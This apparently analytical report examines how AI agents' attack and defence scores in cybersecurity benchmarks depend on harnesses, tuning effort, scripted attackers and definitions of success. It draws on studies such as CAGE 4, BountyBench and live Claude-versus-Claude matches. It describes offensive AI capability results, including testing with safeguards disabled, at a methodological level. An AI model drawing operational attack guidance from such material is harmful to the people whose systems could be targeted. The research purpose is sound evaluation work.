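A rough calculation shows how much the model and the interface each limited the score. Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events on average and reported 113 of them. If those 113 were about 4.5% of the total, a typical hunt contained around 2,500 malicious events. Reporting every malicious event it saw would have raised the score only to about 6%. If it had also written perfect queries, so that all 500 visible entries were malicious, it would have reached about 20%.

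The 46 events that Opus saw but did not report are failures of the model's judgement. It also used its queries inefficiently, since most of the entries it could have viewed were either harmless or never requested. The ten-entry window and the query limit put the remaining 80% of the malicious events out of reach. That figure is only an estimate, because it combines averages from separate reports. A clever query might also pack many events into one entry, which would let Opus see more than 20% of them.

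Some failures are difficult to assign to either the model or the harness. For example, some models stopped before using all their queries because they incorrectly assessed the task as complete. This is the model's error, but a harness could catch it by prompting the model to check for attack stages it hadn't covered. A rerun with a wider window and this reminder would show how much of the failure is due to the model.

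Other work suggests that the harness matters a lot in this kind of task. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) gave models raw security logs from a live network. The best model processed the logs 3.7 times too slowly to keep up, and fewer than one in 25 of its detections were correct. They conclude that no model, however capable, could do the job from raw logs. They built a layer that groups events by the account or machine responsible and passes on a short list of warning signs. Their claim about all models goes beyond the few they tested, and speed isn't a problem in Simbian's fixed database. But a human analyst wouldn't normally read raw logs ten lines at a time.

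*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also reports better results when models follow a structured sequence of hunting steps than when they reason freely. Simbian's test did not give models such a sequence.

Simbian has a commercial interest in the result, because it says in its press release that models fail at defence "without a Sophisticated Harness" and it sells agents built on one. It therefore had little reason to give the tested models a better harness, though this doesn't make its measurements wrong. The 95% accuracy it claims for its own product comes from customers' networks, not the benchmark, and Simbian doesn't explain in the release how it measured accuracy.

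If the 95% figure is right, it undermines Kumar's claim that defence is fundamentally harder. The models would be capable of the work with suitable software around them, and the benchmark would mainly have measured the lack of that software.

### An under-built attacker

Many studies of automated defence score the defender against a scripted attacker, which follows a fixed sequence of steps or picks its next action with fixed probabilities. It doesn't plan and usually doesn't respond to what the defender does, so a good defence score may only mean that the script was easy to stop.

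CAGE Challenge 4 is a widely used simulation in which a team of defender agents protects a company network from a scripted attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the simulation using the two defenders with public code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Both defenders were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes over many practice rounds, and neither is a language model. Damage counts as negative points, so a score closer to zero is better.

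KEEP scored −187 and H-MARL scored −136 against the standard attacker. Rice and colleagues then wrote a more damaging attacker by hand, without a language model or automated search. It can take the same actions as the standard attacker, but it tries to exploit machines and gain full control sooner. Once it has full control, it spends far less time exploring and more time disrupting services. It also tends to return to machines it already controls.

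KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL's to −843, about six times the original damage. For KEEP, the audit also tested attackers between the two extremes:

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| More aggressive actions, machines chosen at random | −317 |
| The same, with 16% of the choice weighted towards machines it fully controls | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (the full version) | −1,116 |

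Most of the extra damage comes from a simple rule that the attacker returns to machines it already controls. The changes didn't require a clever attacker, and an engineer could make all of them by editing a few probability tables. A study that used only the standard attacker would have made KEEP look much stronger than it is.

The defenders had trained against the standard attacker, so some of the fall may come from facing unfamiliar behaviour. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against the damaging attacker in three separate runs. KEEP regained an average of 26, 72 and 109 points in these runs, out of the 928 it had lost. Longer training might recover more.

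The same benchmark can also make a defender look too weak. While a defender agent is busy with one action, the simulator discards any new command without an error message. If the discarded command was a Restore, which resets a machine from a clean copy, the team still loses a point. KEEP's software checks whether an agent is busy before sending a command. Without this check, the same trained defender lost about 100 more points per round, almost entirely from penalties for Restores that never ran.

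A language-model defender from an earlier study seems to have had this problem. Rice and colleagues point out that its instructions gave it no option to wait. In one round, 101 of its 499 recorded actions were grouped as cases where the agent noted that it was still setting up a decoy but issued another command anyway. The simulator discards commands sent during that setup. The model's apparent skill therefore depended partly on whether its harness let it wait.

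Newer studies of language-model defenders still use scripted attackers. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested six models on simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. The attacker always scanned the network, looked for a way to another machine, took control and attacked a server, in that order. The defender could isolate machines or set up decoys. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, limited successful movement between machines to about 1% of steps on all three networks.

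The study tested whether one model could defend networks of different sizes without retraining, and a fixed attacker is a sensible choice for that. We can't tell from the results whether the defender would hold off an attacker that recognises a decoy or changes its plan after losing a machine.

BlueSTAR faced a more persistent opponent. If a stolen password stops working, the attacker obtains another, and if the defender blocks one route, the attacker tries the next on a list. In one attack, BlueSTAR lost all five targets when it used only its fixed rules, but protected all five with its language model switched on. But Boboila and colleagues exclude attackers that change their methods after studying the defender's behaviour, and call this an open problem. Such attackers are more likely to appear in matches between live agents.

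### Which way each inequality pushes the role gap

Anything that lowers the defence score or raises the attack score moves the role gap towards attack:

| Inequality | Effect on the scores | The role gap moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers tune only the attacker's harness | Attack score rises | Attack |
| Engineers tune only the defender's harness | Defence score rises | Defence |
| The defender sees its logs through a narrow interface | Defence score falls | Attack |
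| The defender faces a weak scripted attacker | Defence score rises | Defence |
| The model refuses to attack | Attack score falls | Defence |
| The model refuses to defend | Defence score falls | Attack |

The first two rows assume that the tuning works, which it did not for ARTEMIS on Cybench.

When several inequalities affect the same study, the direction of the overall bias may be impossible to work out. The language-model defender in CAGE 4 lost commands because of its harness, which lowered its score, but it also faced an easy attacker, which raised its score. No one has measured both effects for that agent. Similarly, a lab could spend months on an attacker's harness and then run it with a model that refuses most attacks. The refusals could offset the advantage the attacker gained from the extra engineering, so a role gap near zero would not show that the two sides had been treated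 equally.

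## What could equal effort mean?

An evaluator who wants to treat attacker and defender agents equally first has to choose what to hold equal. There are at least four candidates:

1. Both roles run in the same harness.
2. Both roles get the same development budget, counted in hours, expertise and trial runs.
3. Engineers improve each role's harness until it reaches its plateau.
4. Each role gets the effort that real attackers or real defenders would spend on it.

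The choice matters because the same model can come out ahead on defence under one of these meanings and ahead on attack under another.

### How the gap depends on the harness

Each role's score is its score on the shared baseline harness plus its harness gain. The reported role gap is therefore the baseline gap plus the defender's harness gain, minus the attacker's.

Take an invented example. With the baseline harness, a model scores 35 on defence and 30 on attack. After engineers tune a harness for each role, it scores 52 and 55. The defender's gain is 17 points and the attacker's is 25, and the evaluator could report any of four gaps:

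| Harnesses (invented scores) | Defence | Attack | Role gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for both roles | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| Tuned for attack only | 35 | 55 | −20 |
| Tuned for defence only | 52 | 30 | +22 |
| Tuned for both roles | 52 | 55 | −3 |

Tuning both roles changes the gap from +5 to −3, because tuning helps the attacker more. Which figure is fair depends on what equal effort means, and so does the size of the bias in the attacker-only result. Measured against the baseline gap, that result is off by 25 points. If the tuned scores are plateaus and the evaluator wanted the gap between them, it is off by 17, because the untuned defender is 17 points below its plateau.

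### The same harness for both roles

A shared harness takes little work, and outsiders can easily check that both roles used it, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as the same. Kassianik and colleagues gave their attacker a shell and Python, while their defender also got log searches, web search and lookups of domain records. With only the attacker's tools, the defender couldn't have searched the logs and would have had nothing to investigate.

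A harness can also suit one role better than the other. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested agents on 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. One task was to exploit the vulnerability, and another was to patch it. Some agents ran in Claude Code or Codex, which have special tools for editing code. Others ran in a plain harness that passed the model's shell commands straight to a Kali Linux machine.

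In Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched 87.5% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 57.5%, a role gap (patch rate minus exploit rate) of +30 percentage points. In the plain harness, it exploited 67.5% and no model patched more than 60%, so its gap was −7.5 points or lower. Each comparison used the same harness for both roles, but the model was better at patching in Claude Code and better at exploiting in the plain harness.

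The harness may not explain the whole difference, because the plain-harness version used extended thinking and was limited to 50 model calls, and the sample was only 40 vulnerabilities. But the other coding-harness results also favoured patching by a wide margin, while the plain-harness agents were roughly balanced. It makes sense that a tool designed for changing code would be better at patching.

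*SEC-bench* (2025) found similar variation among coding harnesses. With o3-mini, the gap between the success rates for patching and triggering vulnerabilities was 21.2 points in SWE-agent and 7.5 in OpenHands. Some of this difference may be noise, because five repeats of the SWE-agent configuration had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. With a third harness, Aider, Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched 20% of the vulnerabilities but triggered only 1.2% (one of 80).

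A shared harness is a useful reference point, but the gap it reveals between attackers and defenders applies only to that harness. Choosing a coding harness, for example, probably favours defenders.

### The same development budget

The second option is to give each role, say, three weeks of one engineer's time and 100 trial runs. But an hour of work can improve results much more in one role than in the other. The months of work on ARTEMIS, for example, made almost no difference to its Cybench score.

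*SEC-bench* shows that the same design change can help one agent much more than another. It describes an agent system that prepared the benchmark's tasks, in which an exploiter agent reproduced each vulnerability from a bug report and a fixer agent produced a working fix. Replacing a single-agent design with one that split the job among specialists under a manager raised the fixer's success rate from 58.3% to 81.2% and the exploiter's from 33.3% to 35.6%.

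These rates come from few cases. The agents worked in sequence on 50 vulnerabilities, and the fixer ran only if the exploiter had succeeded, so the fixer's rates are 7 of 12 and 13 of 16. The fixer could also often start from the developers' own repair. We can't infer from the comparison how much such a redesign would help a defender in general, but it shows that the same engineering idea can help two roles by very different amounts.

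Trial runs are easier to count than hours, and a little probability shows how much they matter. Suppose an engineer tries *n* configurations of a harness and each one's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20% and 50%. The best score is below some value *v* only if all *n* scores are, which has probability ((*v* − 20)/30)^*n*. The expected best score is then

20 + 30 × *n*/(*n* + 1).

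The expected best score is 35% for one configuration, 42.5% for three and about 48.6% for 20. A team that tries 20 configurations for attack and three for defence should therefore expect attack to lead by about six percentage points, even if the two roles are equally easy.

Some or all of that lead may be due to luck. If the configurations really differ in quality, the best one will keep its advantage on held-out tasks. If they are all equally good, the winner's score should fall back to about 35%, and the extra trials will have produced no real improvement.

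*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem in language processing, where researchers often compared models after tuning some much more than others. The paper proposed reporting the expected best score for every tuning budget up to the one used. In one test, the researchers tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. A simple statistical method had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to ten settings, after which a neural network did better.

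An evaluator who gave both methods five trials would have picked a different winner from one who gave both 50, though both comparisons used equal budgets. The same could happen with attack and defence, because attack harnesses give faster feedback and attack scores may therefore rise sooner. In the invented example, suppose one week of work raises attack from 30 to 50 and defence only from 35 to 39, and both roles reach their tuned scores after two months. Equal effort then produces three different gaps (defence minus attack): +5 with no tuning, −11 after one week each, and −3 after two months.

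Dodge and colleagues doubt that equal trial counts are fair. Their two classifiers had different settings to tune, and researchers may already have known roughly which settings work best for a popular method. Attack engineers have a similar head start when they can copy from years of published capture-the-flag harnesses. An equal budget that starts today doesn't include that earlier work.

The curves can also be biased. To estimate the expected best of *n* trials, the original method in effect redraws *n* scores from the observed ones, allowing repeats. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average, and that averaging over sets of *n* different trials corrects it. In the 20–50% example, a role with three trials would get an estimate of 40% on average instead of 42.5%, and a role with 20 trials would get about 47.8%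 instead of 48.6%. The error is larger for the less-tuned role, so it exaggerates the lead of the more heavily tuned one.

Both methods also assume that the trials are independent random draws. Harness work breaks this assumption because engineers watch an agent fail and then rewrite its harness, so each attempt is usually better informed than the last. For harness work, the curve is better treated as a record of what one team achieved with each amount of effort than as a prediction for another team.

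### Both roles at their plateau

Comparing plateaus is closest to what most people mean when they ask whether a model is better at attack or defence, because neither score is limited by a shortage of engineering. Even if defence takes five times as long to tune, the comparison holds provided someone does the work.

It is hard to know when to stop tuning a harness. In the 20–50% example, an engineer who has tried 20 configurations can expect another 20 to add only 0.7 points. But that plateau applies only to variations on the same kind of harness. The old InterCode harness showed GPT-4o only its last five actions. A team that kept rewording that harness's prompt might have reached a plateau about 40 points below what a harness with full memory could reach.

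For this reason evaluators often describe their scores as lower bounds. According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds because better elicitation can make a large difference. This is sensible for a single score but not for the role gap, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound. If the attacker is 10 points short of its plateau and the defender is 2 points short, the reported gap is 8 points too favourable to defence. If the shortfalls are reversed, it is 8 points too favourable to attack.

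An easy grader can also make scores level off while there is still room to improve. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 repair agents on 213 tasks. Many benchmarks accept a repair if the program no longer crashes on the one input that revealed the flaw, and the top three agents passed this check more than 97% of the time. When the researchers tried further crashing inputs, the pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When the repaired program also had to keep its intended behaviour, about half of the repairs passed. An engineer who tuned a harness against the single-input check would have seen almost no room for improvement.

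Evaluators can also confuse a plateau in elicitation with a plateau in the run budget. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defence questions, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This suggests that the original limit was high enough, but it is little evidence of whether a better harness would help. Kassianik and colleagues think that extra spending on these questions often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the key piece of evidence. If so, a harness that made the agent check its evidence earlier might help more than the extra spending did.

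### The effort each side would realistically spend

A government preparing for attacks may care more about what people will do with a model than about what it could do after unlimited engineering. The evaluator would then give the attacker agent the harness a criminal group is likely to have, and the defender agent the harness a typical company is likely to run.

Real attackers can put in a lot of effort. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a report of a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits. The first successful attack came in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. An evaluator who assumed criminals would run one agent from a bare command line would have seriously underestimated this attacker.

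But there is no single realistic attacker or defender. A small hospital might install a free tool with its default settings, while a large software company might spend months building a repair system. Against the tuned attacker from the invented example, the gap is −20 for the hospital and −3 for the software company, with the same model on both sides. The −20 may be what a hospital regulator needs to know, but someone who reads it as a property of the model will miss that a better defensive harness would remove most of the gap.

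The estimate can also go out of date quickly, because harnesses are easy to copy. ARTEMIS took a research team a long time to build, but its code is public, so an attacker can now run it for the price of the model calls. The evaluator has to estimate what people can copy as well as what they would build themselves.

### Attack and defence have no common scale

Even with equal effort, a gap of +5 wouldn't mean that defence is five points ahead. An attack score of 55% and a defence score of 52%, for example, are percentages of different things.

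Heldt and colleagues avoid treating attack and repair scores as the same quantity. When their tasks give partial credit, they call the repair score minus the attack score a "score contrast", because the two roles have different success criteria. The criteria also differ in their pass-or-fail tests, where an attack passes if it sets off the flaw, while a repair has to apply, build and stop the known exploit.

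The evaluator's choice of what counts as success can therefore determine which side leads. Suppose an attack agent succeeds against 70% of its targets, and a repair agent passes the single-input check 97% of the time. The repair agent appears to be 27 points ahead. If the same repairs must also stop other crashing inputs and preserve the program's behaviour, only about 50% pass, which puts the repair agent about 20 points behind.

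Defence scores also depend on whether the evaluator counts fixed flaws or secure programs. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) requires the defender to find and fix every vulnerable place in a program, without being told what the weakness is, where it occurs or how many places need fixing. If an agent fixes each flaw with 90% probability, independently of the others, it fixes all five flaws in a program only 59% of the time. An evaluator could therefore correctly report a score of 90% by counting flaws or 59% by counting secure programs.

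Changes in the gap between models are safer to read than its level. Suppose a stricter test takes *c* points off every model's defence score. It lowers the gap for model 1 and the gap for model 2 by *c* each, so the difference between them stays the same:

(*D*<sub>1</sub> − *c* − *A*<sub>1</sub>) − (*D*<sub>2</sub> − *c* − *A*<sub>2</sub>) = (*D*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>) − (*D*<sub>2</sub> − *A*<sub>2</sub>).

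Heldt and colleagues ran two OpenAI models in the same harness on the same 209 known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs, so its gap (repair rate minus attack rate) was 17.7 points lower. We can reasonably conclude that the models differed mostly in attack, without deciding what a gap of zero would mean.

This only works if the test and the harness affect both models equally, and they may not. The three best agents in *PatchBench* were within three points of one another on the single-input check but up to seven points apart when tested on more crashing inputs, so the stricter test lowered some agents' scores more than others'. A ceiling causes a similar problem, because GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 of 209 attacks and a better attacker could hardly have widened the difference. The harness matters too, since switching between Starace's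 three harnesses barely changed some models' scores but changed others by more than 20 points.

### Should a risk assessor over-equip the attacker?

Someone assessing the danger of a new model could reject the idea of equal effort altogether. If they underestimate the model's ability to attack, a developer may release a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. That mistake is much worse and harder to undo than overestimating the ability, which makes the release later or more restricted than necessary. Testers also have only a short time before a release, while attackers can keep improving their harnesses for as long as they have access to the model. So the assessor should give the attacker agent the best available harness and remove the safeguards, whether or not the defender gets the same treatment.

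Some evaluators already equip attackers this way. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents a vulnerable program and its patched version, both without source code, and asked them to work out the flaw and exploit it. The main experiments ran with safeguards disabled to find the limit of what the agents could do. With safeguards on, the test might have measured mostly refusals. The best agent recovered the flaw in 88% of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20%.

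The objection is right about the attack score, which is then a cautious upper bound that real attackers are unlikely to exceed. But the bound holds only for attackers with fewer resources than the testers.

An unbiased comparison still needs a tuned defender. Without one, the result in the invented example is −20. An evaluator can report that figure as a pessimistic case for defence, ideally next to the +22 that comes from tuning only the defender.

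The pessimistic figure can do harm even if it seems cautious. A regulator who takes −20 to be the balance between attack and defence may withhold the model from defenders as well as attackers. Those defenders then lose a tool that could have gained them 17 points with a better harness. Overestimating the attacker's lead is the safer mistake only if defenders have little to gain from the model.

A comparison that equips one side better can still be conclusive if the other side wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller tuning budget comes out ahead, giving it more would not change the result. Similarly, if an untuned defender beats a heavily tuned attacker on some test, more work on the defender can only widen its lead on that test. If the attacker wins instead, the cause could be the role, the tuning or both.

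Kassianik and colleagues raise a different concern about tests of peak attack ability. They consider such tests useful but incomplete, because a security team works within a budget and needs to know what a model can do for a given cost. They think the attack score should be accompanied by a defence score, even when no one intends to subtract one from the other.

### Equal improvement can still change who wins

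Cosandal and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the balance between attack and defence shifts even when AI improves both by the same factor.

New flaws appear in the defender's software at a constant average rate. The defender takes some time to discover each one and then puts it in a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers who know about a flaw attract more attackers, and each of them leaves after exploiting it. The model calculates how many times attackers exploit a flaw, on average, before the defender patches it.

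Two things have to hold for this average to be finite. The growth rate of the attackers (the rate at which each attracts others, minus the rate at which each leaves) must be lower than the rate at which the defender discovers flaws. It must also be lower than the effective patching rate, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. In the paper's numerical example, AI then doubles the capabilities of both sides:

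| | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth rate | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

Before the change, both defensive rates are higher than the attackers' growth rate. Afterwards, patching is six times as fast, but discovery is only twice as fast, and the attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate. Most flaws still have a limited number of exploits, but the few that stay undiscovered for a long time attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw has no limit.

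The result depends on which rates the researchers doubled. They doubled the rate at which attackers attract others but left the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and leaves at 0.25, so the net growth rate rose almost fourfold. If AI also doubled the exploit rate, which seems at least as plausible, the growth rate would be 0.30. The paper's formula then gives about 7 expected exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. The average also stays finite in a version the paper analyses where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

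The numbers are illustrative rather than measured, so we can't use the model to predict whether AI will make real systems less safe. But it does show that the number of successful attacks can change even when the role gap is zero and is measured with perfectly equal effort. It also gives a reason to look at each defensive task separately. After the doubling, a harness that only patched flaws faster would leave the average unbounded, because discovery limits the defender.

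## What do live matches between attacking and defending agents show?

In a live match, an attacker agent tries to break into a service while a defender agent repairs it. Researchers have run hundreds of such matches. Attackers often fail against services they could break into if nobody defended them. It is still unclear whether AI is better at attack or defence, because the answer depends on how a successful defence is defined, and no study has measured the elicitation effort behind each role.

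### Attack tests without a defender

Most attack scores come from targets that nobody is defending. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

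The network's machines ran automated protection software, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore experiment for a median of 15.4 hours without anyone locking it out. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that attack evaluations should include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It also warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive, which helps explain why there are so few.

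### Claude against Claude

In the first of these studies, published in October 2025, Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice and contests. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to attack the other team's machine and protect their own. Each team had one attacker agent and one defender agent, for a total of 46 attacks and 46 defences.

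All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4 in CAI, an open-source harness that can run several agents side by side. A team earned 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user of the other machine could read and 200 for one that required full control. It could also earn up to 200 points for keeping its own services available.

The attackers logged in to the other team's machine or ran a command on it in 13 cases (28.3%). In six of those cases they went on to capture the user flag, and in one they took full control. The defenders found at least one vulnerability in 28 cases (60.9%) and patched at least one in 25 (54.3%).

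Defenders lead by 26 points on these figures, but only 11 of the 25 that patched something kept their services fully available. Some defenders had changed settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote login. The opposing attacker still got in in four of the 11 cases, which leaves seven defences (15.2%) with a patch, full availability and no intruder.

Defenders that patched nothing kept full availability more often than those that patched something. According to the match table, 14 of the 21 that patched nothing (67%) kept it, compared with 44% of the others. In one match on a machine called Juggler, a defender repaired a flaw but lost 29 availability points, and its team lost to an opponent that had neither found nor patched anything.

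Patching also did little to keep attackers out. They got into 8 of the 25 machines with a patch and 5 of the 21 without one. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a machine with obvious flaws is probably easier both to patch and to break into. But a patch can also come too late or fix the wrong flaw, so the patching rate is a poor measure of how well the machines were protected.

### Five definitions of a successful defence

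Balassone and colleagues compare the attack rate with three definitions of successful defence. Their match table allows two more, which don't require the defender to have patched anything:

| A defence succeeds if | Success rate | Role gap against initial access (28.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intruder gets in | 71.7% | +43.5 |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% | +26.1 |
| No intruder gets in and services stay fully available | 39.1% | +10.9 |
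| The defender patches a flaw and services stay fully available | 23.9% | −4.3 |
| All three conditions hold | 15.2% | −13.0 |

The same 23 matches can therefore give defence a 43-point lead or attack a 13-point lead. The first row is generous to defenders because they get credit whenever the attacker is incompetent. The last row is harsh because a defender that patched nothing fails even if its machine stayed safe and available.

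The paper tests stricter definitions of success for defence but not for attack, which it counts as successful once the attacker gets in, although that is only the first step. If the attacker must also capture the user flag, the attack rate falls from 28.3% to 13.0%, slightly below the strictest defence rate of 15.2%.

The third row may be the closest to what a company wants from a defender, but it doesn't show how much the defender contributed. Hack The Box didn't provide lists of the flaws in each machine, so the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether an attack had failed because of the defence, a mistake by the attacker or inaction.

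### What "identical conditions" included

Balassone and colleagues say they tested both roles under identical conditions. The model, the harness, the machines and the time limit were indeed the same, but several other things differed:

| Condition | Attacker agent | Defender agent | Likely effect on the role gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The target's network address | The administrator password for its own machine | Towards defence |
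| Instructions | Use the quickest methods | Back up files, keep services running, look for intrusions | Unknown |
| Harness faults | Trouble opening a remote command line | Too little memory for long file searches | Unknown |
| Human help | Advice on other ways to open a command line | Redirection when the agent lost focus | Unknown |

The most important difference between the two sides was probably that the defender could read the source code and settings of every service, while the attacker had to work out what was running from the outside. Defenders noticed the flaw in all four cases involving SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, but no attacker got into those machines. For command injection, which lets an attacker run system commands, defenders noticed the flaw in 10 of 16 cases and attackers gained access in 8 of 16. These numbers are small, and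 the researchers treat the breakdown as exploratory.

They suggest that the defenders did better because language models are better at recognising patterns than at creating new ones, and defence depends more on recognition. None of their experiments tests this idea. The defender's ability to read the vulnerable code is a simpler explanation, and an evaluator could check it by giving the attacker the same code.

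Unequal access is realistic, since companies have administrator rights on their own servers. It belongs to the run budget, and an evaluator may have good reasons to keep it. But the 26-point lead comes from matches in which only the defender had the password, so we can't read it as a difference in Claude's skill at the two jobs.

The role prompts may also have affected the results. The defender's instructions to make backups and keep services running could have prevented some availability losses. The attacker's instruction to work quickly suited a short match but may have discouraged a thorough search. The agents were also told not to overload or destroy systems, which rules out some ways of making an opponent lose availability points. The researchers tried only one prompt for each role, so the harness gain from either prompt is unknown.

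CAI also had trouble with netcat, a standard tool for making a hacked machine connect back to the attacker and accept commands. People had to steer the attacker agents towards other methods, which took time, and the agents didn't always follow the advice. Later versions of CAI have fixed the problem, so the same model might now break in more often. The human help was a form of elicitation during the scored run, and the paper doesn't report how many minutes of it each role received.

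Both roles had the same 15-minute limit, but it may have hurt attackers more. A defender can finish a useful repair in a few minutes, whereas an attacker has to find a flaw, exploit it and gain more control. One attacker found a route to full control but ran out of time before capturing any flag. A 15-minute match also couldn't have detected attacks as long as those on Zero Energy, where the median run took about 60 times the length of a match for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 170 times for GPT-6 Astra.

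### Two copies of the same team

The matches also show how much results can vary between nominally identical agent systems. Both teams used the same model, harness and pair of agents, but Team 2 won nine matches and lost two, with twelve draws. If the teams were equally strong, the decisive matches would split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time.

Team 1 got into its opponent's machine in eight matches, and its opponent got into Team 1's in five. Team 1's recorded model costs were also higher, at $112 compared with $82. It lost mostly on availability. The winner had more flag points than the loser in only one decisive match.

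The lopsided result may be due to luck, or to a difference in setup or human help that favoured Team 2. The researchers did not randomise or alternate the agents' order and settings. A difference that can arise between two copies of one system could also arise between two different systems, so a handful of matches is a weak basis for ranking them.

We also can't tell from the costs whether the attacking and defending agents had equal run budgets, because the paper adds their spending together. A future study could avoid this by logging tokens and human interventions separately for each agent.

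### Does the statistical test support the result?

Balassone and colleagues tested the difference between patching and initial access with Fisher's exact test, which treats all 46 attacks and 46 defences as independent. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.019, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. They acknowledge that the data are paired, but argue that ignoring the pairing is cautious and that a paired test would only strengthen the result.

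The original result holds if we pair each team's attack with its own defence. In the match table, 17 teams patched something but didn't get in, five got in but patched nothing, and the other 24 did both or neither. McNemar's exact test compares the 17 with the five and gives *p* = 0.017, slightly stronger evidence than the original.

But the original test also ignores that the two teams in a match faced the same machine. In the 23 matches, both defenders patched something in nine and neither did in seven, so their results agreed in 16. Both teams may succeed because the machine is easy to patch, so counting their successes as independent overstates the strength of the study's evidence.

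One way to correct for this is to compare whole matches. Patches outnumbered successful entries in ten matches, entries outnumbered patches in four, and the two were equal in nine. If patching and getting in were equally easy, each match's difference would be equally likely to favour either role. Flipping the direction of each difference at random produces a total lead as large as the observed one in about 4.9% of cases.

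Four machines also appear twice in the table. Treating both matches on a machine as one piece of evidence raises the figure to about 13%. Three of these machines account for 11 of the 12 patches in defence's lead. The lead may well be real, since the defenders' better access would be expected to produce one, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published *p*-value suggests.

The researchers describe the results for the stricter definitions as near-parity because the differences are not statistically significant. But for patching with full availability, the 95% confidence interval for the role gap runs from −22.3 to +13.6 points, so the data are compatible with a large lead for attack, a moderate lead for defence or no difference. More matches could narrow this range, but Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025.

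Some readers may also worry about a conflict of interest, because Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt tools like it. But a strong result in either role would have helped the company, so its interest doesn't clearly favour attack or defence. The researchers also fixed their statistical plan before collecting data and published every match result. A recount of those results reproduces the paper's main percentages, so the doubts are more about the design and interpretation than the reporting.

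### CAIBench and the 2.6-fold claim

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by several of the same researchers, included live matches. The model-against-model matches lasted 20 minutes, used the same harness for every model and mostly ended in ties.

Matches are useful even when many are tied, because a model that can explain a vulnerability may still be unable to exploit it, or to fix it without breaking the service. In the wider benchmark, models scored about 70% on security knowledge questions but only 20–40% in multi-step attack and defence scenarios.

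CAIBench also claims that pairing the right model with the right harness makes up to a 2.6-fold difference in its attack/defence matches. This is evidence that the choice of agent system matters, but evaluators can't use it to work out how much to correct an attack or defence score.

One reason is that the claim covers model and harness together. Suppose a strong model in a good harness scores 52 and a weak model in a poor harness scores 20. The harness might account for nearly all of that 2.6-fold difference or hardly any of it. To find out, the evaluator would also need to test the strong model in the poor harness and the weak model in the good one.

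A ratio also doesn't show the size of the change in points. Increases from 10 to 26 and from 35 to 91 are both 2.6-fold, but the first adds 16 points and the second adds 56. Since each system plays both roles, neither the ratio nor the point change would show which way the gap between attacking and defending had moved.

### CyberArena's league

CyberArena, from October 2026, is much larger. Researchers from 2077AI, the University of California and other institutions ran 466 valid matches in a league of 12 model and harness combinations. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes the design and results.

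A match has three rounds of 20 minutes. At the start of each round, the organisers plant new flags and cancel the old ones. Patches from earlier rounds stay in place, so an attacker may need a new way in after the defender patches the one it was using. Each team has a private development environment for testing and a production environment that its opponent can reach.

The league has 40 challenges, of which the organisers adapted 14 from well-known attack/defence contests and built 26 around publicly known flaws in open-source software. For each flaw, they prepared a vulnerable version and a fixed one, and checked that a known exploit worked only on the vulnerable version. AI agents then reviewed the challenges for fairness and opportunities to cheat, and people did the final check.

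Defenders may rewrite code and restart programs, but they lose points if they block all traffic or break normal functions. Every challenge has its own availability check that uses the service as a customer would. This check is stricter than one that only confirms a program is running.

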